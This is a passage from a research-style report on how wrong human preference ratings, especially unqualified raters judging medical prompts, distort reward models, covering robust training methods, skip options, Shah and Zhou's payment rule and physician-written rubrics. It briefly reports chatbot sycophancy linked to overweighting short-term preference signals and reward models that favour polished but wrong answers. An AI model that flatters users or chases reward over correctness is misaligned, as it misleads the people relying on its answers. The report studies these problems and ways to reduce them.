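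When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the widest reward gaps, most of the signal remained, but swapping the 30% with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed it. Wu connects this with a test of 50 people who rated pairs of answers and then explained their choices. On four of 20 trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they objected only 9% of the time. Weak preferences might be the easiest to change, so real errors could cluster on pairs with narrow gaps, where they do the most harm.

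The answers to a specialist prompt needn't be a close pair in this sense, however. A cardiologist sees a wide gap in quality between Answers A and B, and the reward model may also score them far apart, but in the wrong order. Both of Wu's reward models were small, and the larger one withstood more errors, so the thresholds may not apply to the much larger models that companies use.

The share of preferences that are wrong in practice is uncertain. Gao and colleagues cite estimates of 19% to 37% for crowd workers. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's data on 56.1% of pairs. If Wu's participants and the original raters made independent mistakes equally often, each group would have been wrong about a third of the time, although some of the disagreement must be a matter of taste.

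Nearly all these experiments introduce errors without regard to what raters know. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes reversing the preferences in a fixed share of pairs, chosen uniformly at random, as a standard protocol. This is convenient, but unqualified raters would make few errors on packing lists and many on drug interactions. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) similarly notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and calls learning from such data an open challenge.

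### Training that allows for wrong ratings

Some training methods try to undo the errors. Robust DPO assumes that each preference has the same known probability *ε* of being reversed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss, the quantity that training reduces:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{as rated}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{reversed})}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

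The method trains on the given rating and subtracts part of the training signal the opposite rating would have provided. If the errors come from coin flips, the denominator equals *k*. With 35% errors, the given rating gets a weight of about 2.2 and its opposite a weight of about −1.2. This restores the full signal on average but magnifies every mistake, so the company still needs the extra ratings. At 50% errors, the denominator is zero and the ratings contain no signal to recover.

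The correction can backfire when errors vary by topic. Suppose 80% of prompts are everyday ones with 10% wrong ratings and 20% are specialist ones with 60% wrong ratings, which makes 20% overall. If the company sets *ε* to 0.2, the average weight on the wrong answer changes like this:

| | Everyday prompts | Specialist prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the wrong answer before correction | 10% | 60% | 20% |
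| Weight on the wrong answer after correction | −17% | 67% | 0% |

Overall the correction looks perfect, but it overcorrects the everyday prompts and strengthens the mistakes on the specialist ones.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the error probability depend on the prompt and the two answers, which is more realistic. In its model, people start with a sound preference, which something such as distraction or tampering then reverses. This doesn't describe a generalist who has never heard of the interaction between ibuprofen and apixaban, because that rater has no sound preference to begin with.

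Other methods estimate how far to trust each rater. *RE-PO* (2025) builds on the Dawid-Skene approach. While training the chatbot, it estimates how likely each rating is to be correct and gives doubtful ratings less weight. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) does something similar where several raters have judged the same answers, and explicitly assumes that a true preference exists behind the conflicting votes. This assumption fits the question of whether ibuprofen is safe better than the psychiatrists' dispute about disclaimers.

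*REALM* (2026) learns one number for each rater's expertise without gold labels. It ranked the simulated raters correctly in all 15 tests. Its estimate for the reliable rater, whose true score was 0.9, was between 0.81 and 0.99 on tasks with several possible answers, but only 0.28 on a task with two options. This is a concern because preference ratings usually offer two options.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives each rater a trust score, which training can make positive, close to zero or negative. If the score is negative, the program treats the rater's vote for A as evidence for B. This might help with generalists who are wrong more often than right. The method worked well on simulated control tasks when reliable raters were in the majority.

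Without that majority, the method is likely to favor the misled generalists' votes over the pharmacist's, as the Dawid-Skene model did, and then to reverse hers. A single score per rater also can't describe generalists who are reliable on emails but misled about medicine. Hosseini and colleagues mention work by Czempin and colleagues that lets a rater's expertise vary with the context, but it relies on a trusted set of comparisons to choose the final model.

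Gao and colleagues filtered out doubtful preferences instead of reweighting them, discarding every preference whose estimated probability of being right was below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half the data but still improved the results when the errors were concentrated in close pairs. Filtering did not help when errors were spread uniformly at random, and a threshold of 0.99 left too little data. More dropout and a stronger pull towards the original model, two common ways to stop a model from fitting noise, did not help and sometimes made the results worse.

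The filter's confidence scores came from the same reward model that defined the right answers, an advantage no company has. A company would have to estimate confidence from its own ratings. If the reward model has learned to score Answer D highly, the filter will keep the votes for D and discard the pharmacist's. *DORM* (2025) instead adjusts the weight of each comparison to get the best results on a separate validation set, and its 12-billion-parameter reward model reached 90.5% on RewardBench with 50,000 samples. For specialist prompts, the benefit would depend on who had rated the validation set.

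Response times could also help set the weights. Kaufmann and colleagues treat a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference, comparing each rater only with their own usual speed. In simulations, their method needed 61% to 83% of the data that ordinary training needed to reach the same performance. The method would rightly give more weight to a cardiologist who quickly rejects Answer B, but it would also give more weight to a generalist who quickly chooses that answer because of its timetable.

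Yan and colleagues accept that the reward will be imperfect and try to limit the damage. They give one reward model several scoring heads, and train the chatbot on a mix of the most confident head's score and the lowest score from any head. This guards against answers that the heads score differently. But if all the heads were trained on ratings from generalists who liked Answer D, they will probably all give D a high score.

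As with the Dawid-Skene model, a few gold questions answered by specialists would help with most of these problems.

### Has anyone traced an error in a deployed chatbot to its raters?

None of these studies traces a specialist error in a deployed chatbot to ratings by unqualified people. The closest evidence concerns sycophancy, and Shapira and colleagues describe most of it as observational. They also cite public accounts, including one from OpenAI in 2025, that attribute worse behaviour to overweighting short-term preference signals. These accounts link a fault in a released product to preference data, but the reported problem was how the company weighted the signals, so they are not evidence about the raters' knowledge.

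Even a large error in the data can stay hidden. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, yet people found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release. Anyone with the data could check for this bug because it was in the software, but a generalist's sincere vote for Answer D leaves no such obvious sign of error.

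Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells users that ibuprofen is safe with apixaban. It may have learned this from a website during pre-training, or from an AI judge. To trace the mistake to the raters, the company would first need to show that the model made it less often before training on their ratings. The company would then have to find the relevant comparisons, look up who rated them, replace those ratings with a pharmacist's and retrain the model. If the mistake became rarer, and retraining with the original ratings didn't have the same effect, the original ratings were at least partly the cause. Outsiders can't run this test on a commercial chatbot without the company's ratings, its records of the raters' qualifications and the earlier version of the model.

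## When is skipping better than a forced rating?

A company can rarely trace a chatbot's mistake back to its raters, so it makes sense to keep uninformed ratings out of the data. The obvious way is to let generalists skip specialist prompts. Because a skip only removes a rating, whether the chatbot improves depends on which prompts raters skip and what happens to those prompts afterwards.

### Forcing, discarding and routing

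Suppose a company needs 1,000 comparisons, 200 of them on specialist prompts. Generalists choose the better answer on 90% of the ordinary prompts and 60% of the specialist ones, while specialists choose it on 85% of the specialist ones. These invented figures are enough to compare the company's options.

| What generalists do with the 200 specialist prompts | Ratings collected | Right | Accuracy | Specialist prompts: right, wrong |
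|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate them all (forced) | 1,000 | 840 | 84% | 120, 80 |
| Skip them all, and the company discards them | 800 | 720 | 90% | None |
| Skip half, and the company discards those | 900 | 780 | 86.7% | 60, 40 |
| Skip them all, and specialists rate them | 1,000 | 890 | 89% | 170, 30 |

Discarding the hard prompts gives the highest accuracy, but only because they no longer count. Routing them produces the same 800 ordinary ratings plus 200 specialist ones, most of them right. A company that judged its data by overall accuracy would therefore choose discarding, even though the resulting dataset contains nothing about medicine or law.

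Routing costs more. At the earlier rates of about $8 for a generalist's rating and $58 for a specialist's, forcing costs about $8,000 and routing about $18,000. The extra $10,000 buys 50 more correct ratings, at $200 each. Generalists must also be paid for the time they spend reading prompts they skip.

The specialists cost seven times as much per rating but supply about 12 times as much information. For close comparisons, a rating's value grows with the square of *k*, the share of answers the rater knows. If raters guess the rest at random, 60% accuracy corresponds to a *k* of 0.2 and 85% to a *k* of 0.7. The 200 forced ratings are then worth about eight ratings from someone who always knows the answer, while the 200 specialist ratings are worth about 98.

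The row in which raters skip half the specialist prompts is based on 60% accuracy on the ones they keep. If they skip the prompts they are most likely to get wrong, and are right on 70% of the rest, overall accuracy rises to 87.8%. But a generalist who believes Answer D's account of ibuprofen has no reason to skip. If such mistakes lower accuracy on the remaining specialist prompts to 50%, overall accuracy falls to 85.6%, not much better than with forced ratings.

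A skip does less harm when several people rate the same prompt, because the company loses one vote but keeps the prompt. If 100 raters answer the ibuprofen question, 30 know about the interaction and choose C, as before. The other 70 split 56 for D and 14 for C, so D wins by 56 votes to 44. If a random half of the uninformed raters skip, C wins by 37 to 28. But if the 35 who skip include all 14 who would have chosen C, D still wins, by 35 to 30. So skipping helps here only if the raters who are wrong are reasonably likely to feel unsure.

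### What the reward model does without specialist ratings

A reward model trained without the specialist comparisons still scores medical answers, by extrapolating from the other prompts in its training data. If it has learned nothing about bleeding, the 0.6 it adds for neat headings in the earlier example is enough to make it score Answer B higher.

Suppose the company had instead collected specialist comparisons between answers with similar layouts. If 60% of votes go to the medically correct answer, the Bradley-Terry formula gives correctness a lead of about 0.4, which is still too small to outweigh the headings. If 85% of votes go to it, the lead is about 1.7, and Answer A wins. Forced ratings from generalists would therefore reduce the problem in this case but not fix it.

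The gap can widen as training goes on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a chatbot trained this way may start producing answers unlike any the reward model learned from, and suggests collecting new comparisons during training. That helps with medicine only if someone rates the new medical answers. If generalists keep skipping them and the company keeps discarding them, each new round of comparisons will also lack medical ones. The company could also leave medical prompts out of the reinforcement learning stage, but training on other prompts would still affect how the chatbot writes about medicine.

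A forced rating can be better than a discarded prompt if generalists are right more often than not and their mistakes are random. An average accuracy of 60% doesn't guarantee this. Suppose generalists rate 200 specialist prompts. They are right 80% of the time on 120 of them, but only 30% of the time on the other 80, where the wrong answer is polished. Their average is still 60%, but their ratings on those 80 prompts train the reward model to prefer the wrong answer.

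If the company could identify those 80 prompts and send only them to specialists, it would have 884 correct ratings out of 1,000. That is almost as many as if it had sent all 200, for 40% of the cost of the specialists' time. Raters' skips are an unreliable way to find these prompts, because generalists feel sure about them.

Disagreement between reward models may also help identify prompts that need a specialist. In simulations, Daniels-Koch and Freedman chose comparisons that fell within one teacher's specialty and on which several copies of the reward model disagreed. Sending these to the most reliable teacher gave an average reward of 794 for balancing the pole and 939 for walking, compared with 756 and 890 when they considered disagreement alone. These gains are small relative to the variation between runs. Copies trained on the same misled ratings may also agree on exactly the prompts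 that need a specialist.

Discarded comparisons may be worth rating again. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a reward model improved when its developers relabelled discarded comparisons and added them back. The paper warns that this is a purely empirical observation, and that not all the discarded comparisons were wrong or useless. Language models and reward models had chosen what to discard, so the result doesn't directly concern prompts that human raters skip, but it does suggest that a company should store skipped prompts instead of deleting them.

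### Giving doubtful ratings less weight

A company can also keep a doubtful rating but give it less weight. When raters vote independently on a question with two possible answers, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability *p* is the logarithm of the odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers* (Geng, Li and Varshney, 2019) cites this as the Chair-Varshney rule.

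| Chance that the rating is right | Odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 85% | 5.7 to 1 | 1.73 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 1 to 1.5 | −0.41 |

A rating that is 60% likely to be right should get a little under a fifth of the weight of one that is 90% likely to be right. This rule is for combining votes on a single question, but a company could use similar proportions to weight each comparison when it trains a reward model. In the first apixaban example, a mistaken vote for B narrowed the gap between the rewards with a strength of 0.69. With a fifth of the weight, that strength falls to about 0.14.

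When raters' accuracy is below 50%, giving their ratings any positive weight does damage, and a low weight only slows it. A negative weight would reverse these ratings, but the company would have to know that the raters were misled before using one, and by then it would probably know the right answer too.

As Geng, Li and Varshney point out, a company doesn't normally know each rater's chance of being right. It could check by asking specialists to rate a sample of the comparisons that generalists marked as doubtful. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the company could barely distinguish 60% accuracy from 50%. With 400 it could do so fairly well, but it would have to pay for 400 specialist ratings. The check makes sense for a project with many thousands of doubtful ratings, but not for one with 1,000.

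Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding ratings that have no opinion behind them, or giving them less weight. They would keep preferences that raters formed on the spot, but interpret them with caution. They also say that nobody has yet established whether filtering or weighting ratings by their consistency tests produces a better reward model.

### Rating part of an answer and adding a note

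Google tells raters to rate the parts they understand and add a note. This can work as well as routing if the company uses the note to send the accuracy question to a specialist. The company then gets the same 89% and keeps the generalist's view of the layout and tone, which a plain skip would lose.

If no specialist sees the prompt, the company can leave out the accuracy rating, which creates the same gap in its medical data as a skip. It can instead give the rating a low weight, which is reasonable if generalists are right more than half the time on the prompts they mark. If Google ignores the notes, it gets the result in the first row of the table, which is 80 wrong ratings on 200 specialist prompts.

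A generalist who believes Answer D will neither skip nor write a note. The marked ratings could even be the better ones if doubtful raters guess at random and are right half the time, while confident raters fall for the polished answer. In that case, a company that gave less weight only to marked ratings would favour the more harmful group.

A separate "cannot judge" box for accuracy would be easier to use than a free-text note, since a program could send the prompt on without interpreting the rater's wording. The box would also change the ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers, which suggests that many people who would otherwise have given an opinion didn't have one.

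### Why pay per task discourages skipping

Raters will use such a box only if it doesn't cost them money. If the company pays only for completed ratings, a rater who doesn't know whether ibuprofen is safe earns nothing for skipping a five-minute task but $1.25 for guessing, at the survey's median wage. Shah and Zhou identify this as a basic fault of ordinary crowdsourcing, where workers earn by the task and so answer questions they are unsure about.

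Paying raters only for correct answers still encourages them to guess. Suppose the company hides three gold questions among a rater's tasks and pays $2.13 for each one the rater gets right. A rater who flips a coin can expect about $1.07 per gold question, compared with nothing for skipping. Guessing pays more than skipping whenever the rater has any chance of being right.

One remedy is to pay for skips. If a correct answer to a gold question earns $2.13 and a skip earns three-quarters of that, or $1.60, then answering pays better only for a rater who is more than 75% sure. Shah and Zhou confirm that a scheme like this encourages people to skip when they should. But it also pays people who contribute nothing. Someone who skips all three gold questions gets $4.80, and someone who answers all three by coin flip can expect $3.20, compared with $6.40 for a perfect rater.

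### Shah and Zhou's payment rule

Shah and Zhou's own rule multiplies a bonus instead of adding up payments. The company chooses a threshold *T* and wants raters to skip when their confidence is below it. Each correct answer to a gold question multiplies the bonus by 1/*T*, a skip leaves the bonus unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. The rater doesn't know which questions are gold.

For a choice between two answers, the threshold *T* must be above one half. A rater who leans towards one answer is at least 50% sure of it, so their confidence would never fall below a lower threshold. With *T* at 0.75, each correct answer increases the bonus by a third. If the bonus starts at $2.70 and there are three gold questions, the highest possible bonus is $6.40, the same maximum as in the additive scheme.

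| Answers to the three gold questions | Additive scheme | Shah and Zhou's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Three right | $6.40 | $6.40 |
| Two right, one skipped | $5.87 | $4.80 |
| One right, two skipped | $5.33 | $3.60 |
| Three skipped | $4.80 | $2.70 |
| Two right, one wrong | $4.27 | $0 |
| Three coin flips, on average | $3.20 | $0.80 |

It takes only a few lines to prove that the rule rewards honest skipping. Suppose a rater's answers to the other gold questions have brought the bonus to *M*, and the rater believes that their answer to this one is right with probability *p*. A skip leaves them with *M*. If they answer, they can expect

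$$p \times \frac{M}{T} + (1-p) \times 0 = \frac{p}{T}\,M$$

This is more than *M* when *p* is above *T*, and less when *p* is below it. If the rater's errors on different questions are independent, the expected bonus is the starting bonus multiplied by *p*/*T* for each gold question they answer. The rater therefore does best by answering every question where *p* is above *T* and skipping the others. This holds whichever questions are gold, so the rater doesn't need to know which ones are.

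Suppose a generalist has earned $3.60 so far and is 60% sure of the answer to a question about ibuprofen. Skipping keeps the $3.60. A right answer raises it to $4.80, and a wrong one reduces it to zero. Answering therefore has an expected value of 60% of $4.80, or $2.88, so the generalist should skip. A pharmacist who also has $3.60 but is 95% sure can expect $4.56 from answering, and should answer.

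The company still has to choose *T*. Shah and Zhou base this choice on the budget, the quality the company wants, and how it will combine the ratings. The earlier example suggests that the choice should also depend on what happens to skipped prompts. If specialists who are right 85% of the time rate them, a high threshold makes sense, up to 0.85 if the specialists' cost doesn't matter. If the company discards them, a lower threshold is better, because a high one would lose many ratings that were more likely to be right than wrong.

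### Why no other rule will do

Shah and Zhou prove that the rule that wipes out the bonus after one mistake is the only one that meets two conditions. First, raters always do best to answer when their confidence is above the threshold and skip when it is below. Second, a rater who answers one or more gold questions, all incorrectly, receives the minimum payment, a condition they call "no free lunch".

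The second condition sounds much weaker than the rule, since it doesn't mention raters who make only one mistake. The proof shows how the two conditions together lead to the stricter result. A rater whose confidence is exactly *T* must gain nothing by switching between answering and skipping, so for any gold question, with the other results held fixed,

$$T \times \text{pay if right} + (1-T) \times \text{pay if wrong} = \text{pay if skipped}$$

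If payments are measured from the minimum, a rater who gets one gold question wrong and skips the rest gets zero under the second condition. In the equation for one of the skipped questions, the right-hand side is this zero. Neither payment on the left can be negative, so both must be zero, and the rater would get nothing even by answering that question correctly. Repeating this step for the remaining questions shows that a single mistake always cancels the bonus.

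If there are no mistakes, "pay if wrong" is always zero, and the equation reduces to "pay if right" equals "pay if skipped" divided by *T*. This is the multiplication by 1/*T*, so no other rule is possible.

Shah and Zhou also prove that their rule pays people who answer at random less than any other rule that rewards skipping at the right threshold. For someone who flips a coin for each answer, the expected bonus halves with each extra gold question, whereas under the additive scheme it stays at half the maximum.

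### The Mechanical Turk experiments

Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk between June and October 2013. They set nine tasks, including recognising the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs, identifying dog breeds and flags, reading number plates and transcribing speech. They assigned 35 workers to each task under each of three arrangements, for 945 worker-task pairings in total. The first arrangement had no skip option and paid a fixed amount per correct gold answer. The second offered an "I'm not sure" option with the multiplying bonus, and the third also asked workers how sure they were.

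Workers who could skip made far fewer mistakes on the questions they answered. That alone proves little, because people make fewer mistakes when they leave out the hard questions. Shah and Zhou ran a better test on the five multiple-choice tasks. They combined the answers of three to 11 workers per question by majority vote and measured accuracy over all the questions. The skip option lowered the error rate in most cases and cut it by half or more in many. The cost was similar or lower, and the workers' comments included no complaints.

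The experiment changed two things at once, since the comparison group had neither the skip option nor the multiplying bonus. An "I'm not sure" button with ordinary pay might have produced some of the same improvement. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary because workers encountered the rule only briefly and for small sums. In the bridge task, the bonus started at 5.9 cents and grew by half with each correct gold answer, which corresponds to a *T* of about 0.67. People might study the rule more carefully, or object to it more strongly, if it determined much of their income.

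They used a *T* of 0.75 only in computer simulations of questions with two options. In these simulations, skipping reduced errors for all five patterns of confidence they tried. The gain was especially large when half of the simulated workers' answers were certain knowledge and half were coin flips, because skipping removed only the coin flips. Adding random errors to the workers' confidence hardly changed the results. But those errors made workers overconfident about as often as underconfident, so the simulations didn't test what happens when generalists lean towards overconfidence.

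### Where the rule could fail

The rule needs gold questions with one correct answer. The questions in Shah and Zhou's experiments all had one, and so does the question of whether ibuprofen is safe with apixaban, if a pharmacist writes the answer. Many ordinary preference ratings, such as whether a reply is too cold, have no single correct answer. Liu and colleagues treat the lack of a true label as one of the main differences between rating chatbots and older labelling work. The gold questions must also cover the specialist prompts. If raters learned that none of the gold questions were about medicine, they could guess on every medical prompt without risking their bonus.

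Raters' confidence must also match their accuracy. Someone who is 95% sure of Answer D will expect answering to raise the bonus by more than a quarter, and so will answer even if D is wrong. A gold question may later cancel the bonus, but the wrong ratings stay in the data unless the company removes them. Rater 2 in the earlier example was right on only 65% of the ratings marked "90% sure", but would answer all of them under this rule and lose money on average by doing so.

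Choosing the number of gold questions means balancing fairness to honest raters against protection from dishonest ones. The figures in the table apply when *T* is 0.75 and the rater answers every question.

| Gold questions | Share of the maximum bonus for skipping everything | Average share for coin flips | Chance that a rater who is right 90% of the time keeps the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 12.5% | 73% |
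| 5 | 24% | 3% | 59% |
| 10 | 6% | 0.1% | 35% |

With ten gold questions, about two in three very good raters would lose the whole bonus. A specialist who is right 85% of the time would keep it one time in five. Shah and Zhou argue that workers do many small tasks a day, so good and bad luck soon average out. Their argument is plausible for bonuses of a few cents, but less so for an evening's work worth $6.40 to someone who depends on the money.

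People who dislike risk will also skip too often. If a rater values money by its square root, so that four times the pay feels only twice as good, they will answer only when more than about 87% sure, not 75%. Shah and Zhou show how to correct for this by adjusting the payments if the company knows how a rater values money. But this varies between raters, and a company can hardly measure it for thousands of people.

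Their third arrangement is gentler on wrong answers given with less confidence. In the bridge task, a wrong answer marked "absolutely sure" cancelled the bonus, but one marked "moderately sure" only halved it. A correct answer raised the bonus by 50% if marked "absolutely sure" and by 40% if marked "moderately sure". A worker maximising the expected bonus would skip below about 56% confidence, choose "moderately sure" up to about 83%, and choose "absolutely sure" above that. In a rating project, raters could use "moderately sure" to submit doubtful ratings, which deserve a lower weight, and they would have a financial reason to label them honestly.

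Shah and Zhou prove that a payment rule must pay more than the minimum for skipping every question if it is to encourage a rater who knows nothing to do so. A rater who would get only the minimum for skipping can't lose by guessing. The $2.70 in the example is therefore partly a payment to raters who don't know the answers for skipping instead of guessing.

But the theory leaves out the time that rating takes. A generalist who answers carefully and is right 90% of the time can expect about $4.67 from the three gold questions. If the batch takes an hour, someone who skips everything in a minute earns far more per hour, as long as there is another batch to skip. A company would need to limit how many batches that person could take, or check whether they had read the prompts. Removing everyone who skips a lot would bring back the pressure to guess.

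An honest skip also has some value to the company. Shah and Zhou note that the pattern of skips shows which questions are hard, so the company can pass those to an expert or to more non-experts. A prompt that 20 generalists have skipped probably needs a specialist. If several raters normally judge each prompt, the missing ratings aren't a random sample, and Shah and Zhou point out that the standard methods for combining workers' answers were not designed for this.

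### When raters fear losing the bonus

Geng, Li and Varshney examined the same payment rule using prospect theory, psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. The theory assumes that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, value each extra dollar a little less than the last, and overrate small probabilities while underrating large ones. Under Shah and Zhou's rule with a *T* of 0.75, a correct answer adds a third to the bonus and a wrong one takes away all of it, so fear of losses matters a great deal.

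Tversky and a colleague found in experiments that people, on average, weigh losses 2.25 times as much as gains. A rater with the average values they measured would skip unless they were about 93% sure. (The formula in Geng, Li and Varshney's paper gives 92%, because it treats the weight on losses slightly differently from their own assumptions.) In the example of 1,000 comparisons, generalists are right on 90% of the ordinary prompts. If they felt about 90% sure of each, they would skip those too, and the company would lose most of its data.

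To make such a rater skip below 75%, the company would have to set *T* at about 0.5, so that the bonus doubles with each correct answer. But a rater who wasn't afraid of losses would then never skip a choice between two answers, so no single threshold suits both raters.

Fear of losses makes raters skip more and overconfidence makes them skip less, but the two effects don't usefully offset each other. If a pharmacist who is justifiably 90% sure skips the ibuprofen question and an overconfident generalist who is 95% sure of Answer D answers it, the company loses a good rating and keeps a bad one.

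Geng, Li and Varshney also considered people who answer without reading. If such people maximise their expected bonus, they should answer everything when *T* is below one half and skip everything when it is above. Some will answer everything anyway, so the paper proposes giving less weight to workers who never skip. In simulations with 50 workers, 14 of whom didn't read the questions, this gave more accurate results than an ordinary majority vote. On prompts about drugs, though, it would also give less weight to pharmacists, who would never skip because they know the subject.

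All of this is theory and simulation. The average values come from other researchers' experiments on risky choices, which didn't involve raters, and they may not apply to a bonus a rater hasn't yet received.

### Bonuses for rating chatbots

None of Shah and Zhou's tasks involved chatbot answers, and Geng, Li and Varshney tested their theory only in simulations. Research on paying chatbot raters has focused on getting them to make an effort. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), for example, studies how to motivate raters to do good work rather than correct their ratings afterwards.

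Liu and colleagues analyse two simple bonuses mathematically. One pays a fixed sum to raters whose measured quality passes a threshold, and the other rises in proportion to that quality. A limited number of expert checks or repeated items can't measure quality exactly, so the company does somewhat worse than if it could see how careful each rater was. Quadrupling the number of checks reduces this shortfall to about a quarter of its size under the proportional bonus, but only to a little under half under the fixed one.

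The model has no skip option, so an honest generalist who has to guess about ibuprofen looks the same as a careless one and earns a smaller bonus. The company could add a skip option and treat two skips of the same prompt as consistent, but then a rater who skipped everything would have a perfect consistency record.

A direct test for chatbot ratings would give three groups of generalists the same mixture of ordinary and specialist prompts. One group would have no skip option, another could skip but would be paid per completed rating, and the third could skip under Shah and Zhou's rule. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of the rule's bonus from the effect of the skip button, which the Mechanical Turk experiments could not do. Specialists would then check all the ratings, including those on persuasive wrong answers. The researchers would also need to train reward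 models on each group's ratings, once without the skipped prompts and once with specialists' ratings for them, and test each model on medical questions with known answers.

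## Can search, rubrics or AI assistance stand in for a specialist?

Sending every skipped prompt to a specialist is expensive, and a company whose users ask about hundreds of fields can hardly recruit specialists in all of them. It may instead let generalists search the web, give them a checklist that a specialist wrote, show them an AI model's criticism of each answer, or have an AI model do the rating.

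### Searching the web

The best-known test of search is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. People with PhDs in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, while skilled non-experts with web access answered only 34% correctly, according to *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The non-experts had at least 30 minutes, according to Steel's *General reasoning benchmark*, another results page.

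Guessing alone would give 25%. If *k* is the share of answers a person knows, the non-expert's 34% corresponds to a *k* of 0.12 and the expert's 65% to 0.53. With the same knowledge, a non-expert choosing between two chatbot answers after half an hour of searching would be right 56% of the time, little better than chance, and an expert would be right 77% of the time.

But Rein and colleagues designed the questions to be "Google-proof", so the result understates what search can do for many specialist prompts. A generalist who looks up apixaban and ibuprofen together will find the bleeding warning within a minute and reject Answer D. The tooth question is harder to look up. Patients often stop apixaban for a few days before major surgery, and a generalist who reads this could take it as support for Answer B.

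Searching has also changed since 2023, because the first thing a rater sees is now often an AI-written summary. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and got an AI Overview, a summary by Google's Gemini, for 96.4% of them. After correcting for their software's mistakes, they estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with a citation. For some questions, physicians had listed in advance a false or harmful claim that an answer might make, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained such a claim. Overviews without sources were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than low-risk ones (6.4%).

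The researchers pasted in long questions word for word, so a rater who searches for just two drug names, for example, could get better results than they did. Still, a contractor who rates Gemini's answers and reads only the top of the results page may just be checking one Gemini answer against another.

Finding the right page also takes skill. For *K-BrowseComp* (2026), four native Korean speakers with ordinary search engines and limited time tried 60 hard search questions about Korea and answered nine correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 26 correctly. The sample is small and the four weren't specialists in anything relevant, but most raters aren't either.

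### Criteria that physicians write once

A rubric puts part of a specialist's knowledge in writing. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 realistic health conversations, and physicians wrote separate criteria for each one. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli and colleagues quote one that gives seven points if an answer "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", and another that deducts eight for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one.

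OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then reads an answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all the criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive points available}}$$

and a negative result counts as zero. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through an answer from their own company's medical assistant. The user has a patient with haemophilia, whose blood doesn't clot properly. The patient is bleeding into a joint, and their blood pressure is falling even though they have received clotting factor.

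| Criterion | Points if met | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to call for emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The answer earns −3 of a possible 25 points, for a score of −0.12, which is raised to zero. If it had opened by telling the user to call the emergency team, it would have earned 17 points and scored 0.68. A generalist might have admired the paragraphs on fluids and clotting factor without noticing that the most urgent instruction was missing. With the rubric, a rater can check for that instruction without specialist knowledge.

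Rubrics therefore save a lot of specialist time when a company has many answers to score. Agnoli and colleagues had no clinical expertise, yet they used GPT-4.1 to check their AI Overviews against 41,180 of HealthBench's criteria. Suppose a physician needs 30 minutes to write a rubric and 10 minutes to rate one answer directly. The rubric then saves time from the fourth answer onward, and reinforcement learning can produce dozens of answers to one prompt.

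The company can't save much more by writing one rubric for everything. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compares consultations by primary care doctors and two AI systems. In ten scenarios, two actors separately played the same patient. Total scores from rubrics written for each case ranked the doctors and the two systems in nearly the same order for both actors (a Kendall's tau-b of 0.915, where 1 is an identical order). Scales meant for any consultation were less consistent, and their consistency was poor for qualities such as explaining clearly. Some of that difference arises because these qualities are more subjective than whether a doctor checked for warning signs.

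### How well a model applies the criteria

Agnoli and colleagues repeated OpenAI's check of its grader on 3,000 examples that physicians had also graded. They used macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.681 against one another.

Neither figure is high. If half the criteria were met and graders erred equally in both directions, a macro-F1 of 0.7 would mean agreement on 70% of criteria, compared with 50% for coin flips. GPT-4.1 therefore matches physicians about as well as they match each other, partly because physicians often disagree. OpenAI's own, larger check covered 60,896 examples. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 did at least as well as the average physician in five of HealthBench's seven themes and was never in the bottom third.

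Studies of Chinese medical chatbots have found similar results. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a physician panel and several AI judges applied the same rubrics. Each judge's agreement with the panel, measured by Gwet's AC1, was between 0.81 and 0.83, about as high as the judges' agreement with one another. AC1 corrects for chance differently from kappa, so these values aren't comparable with the macro-F1 figures. The physicians were slightly more generous with points than the AI judges.

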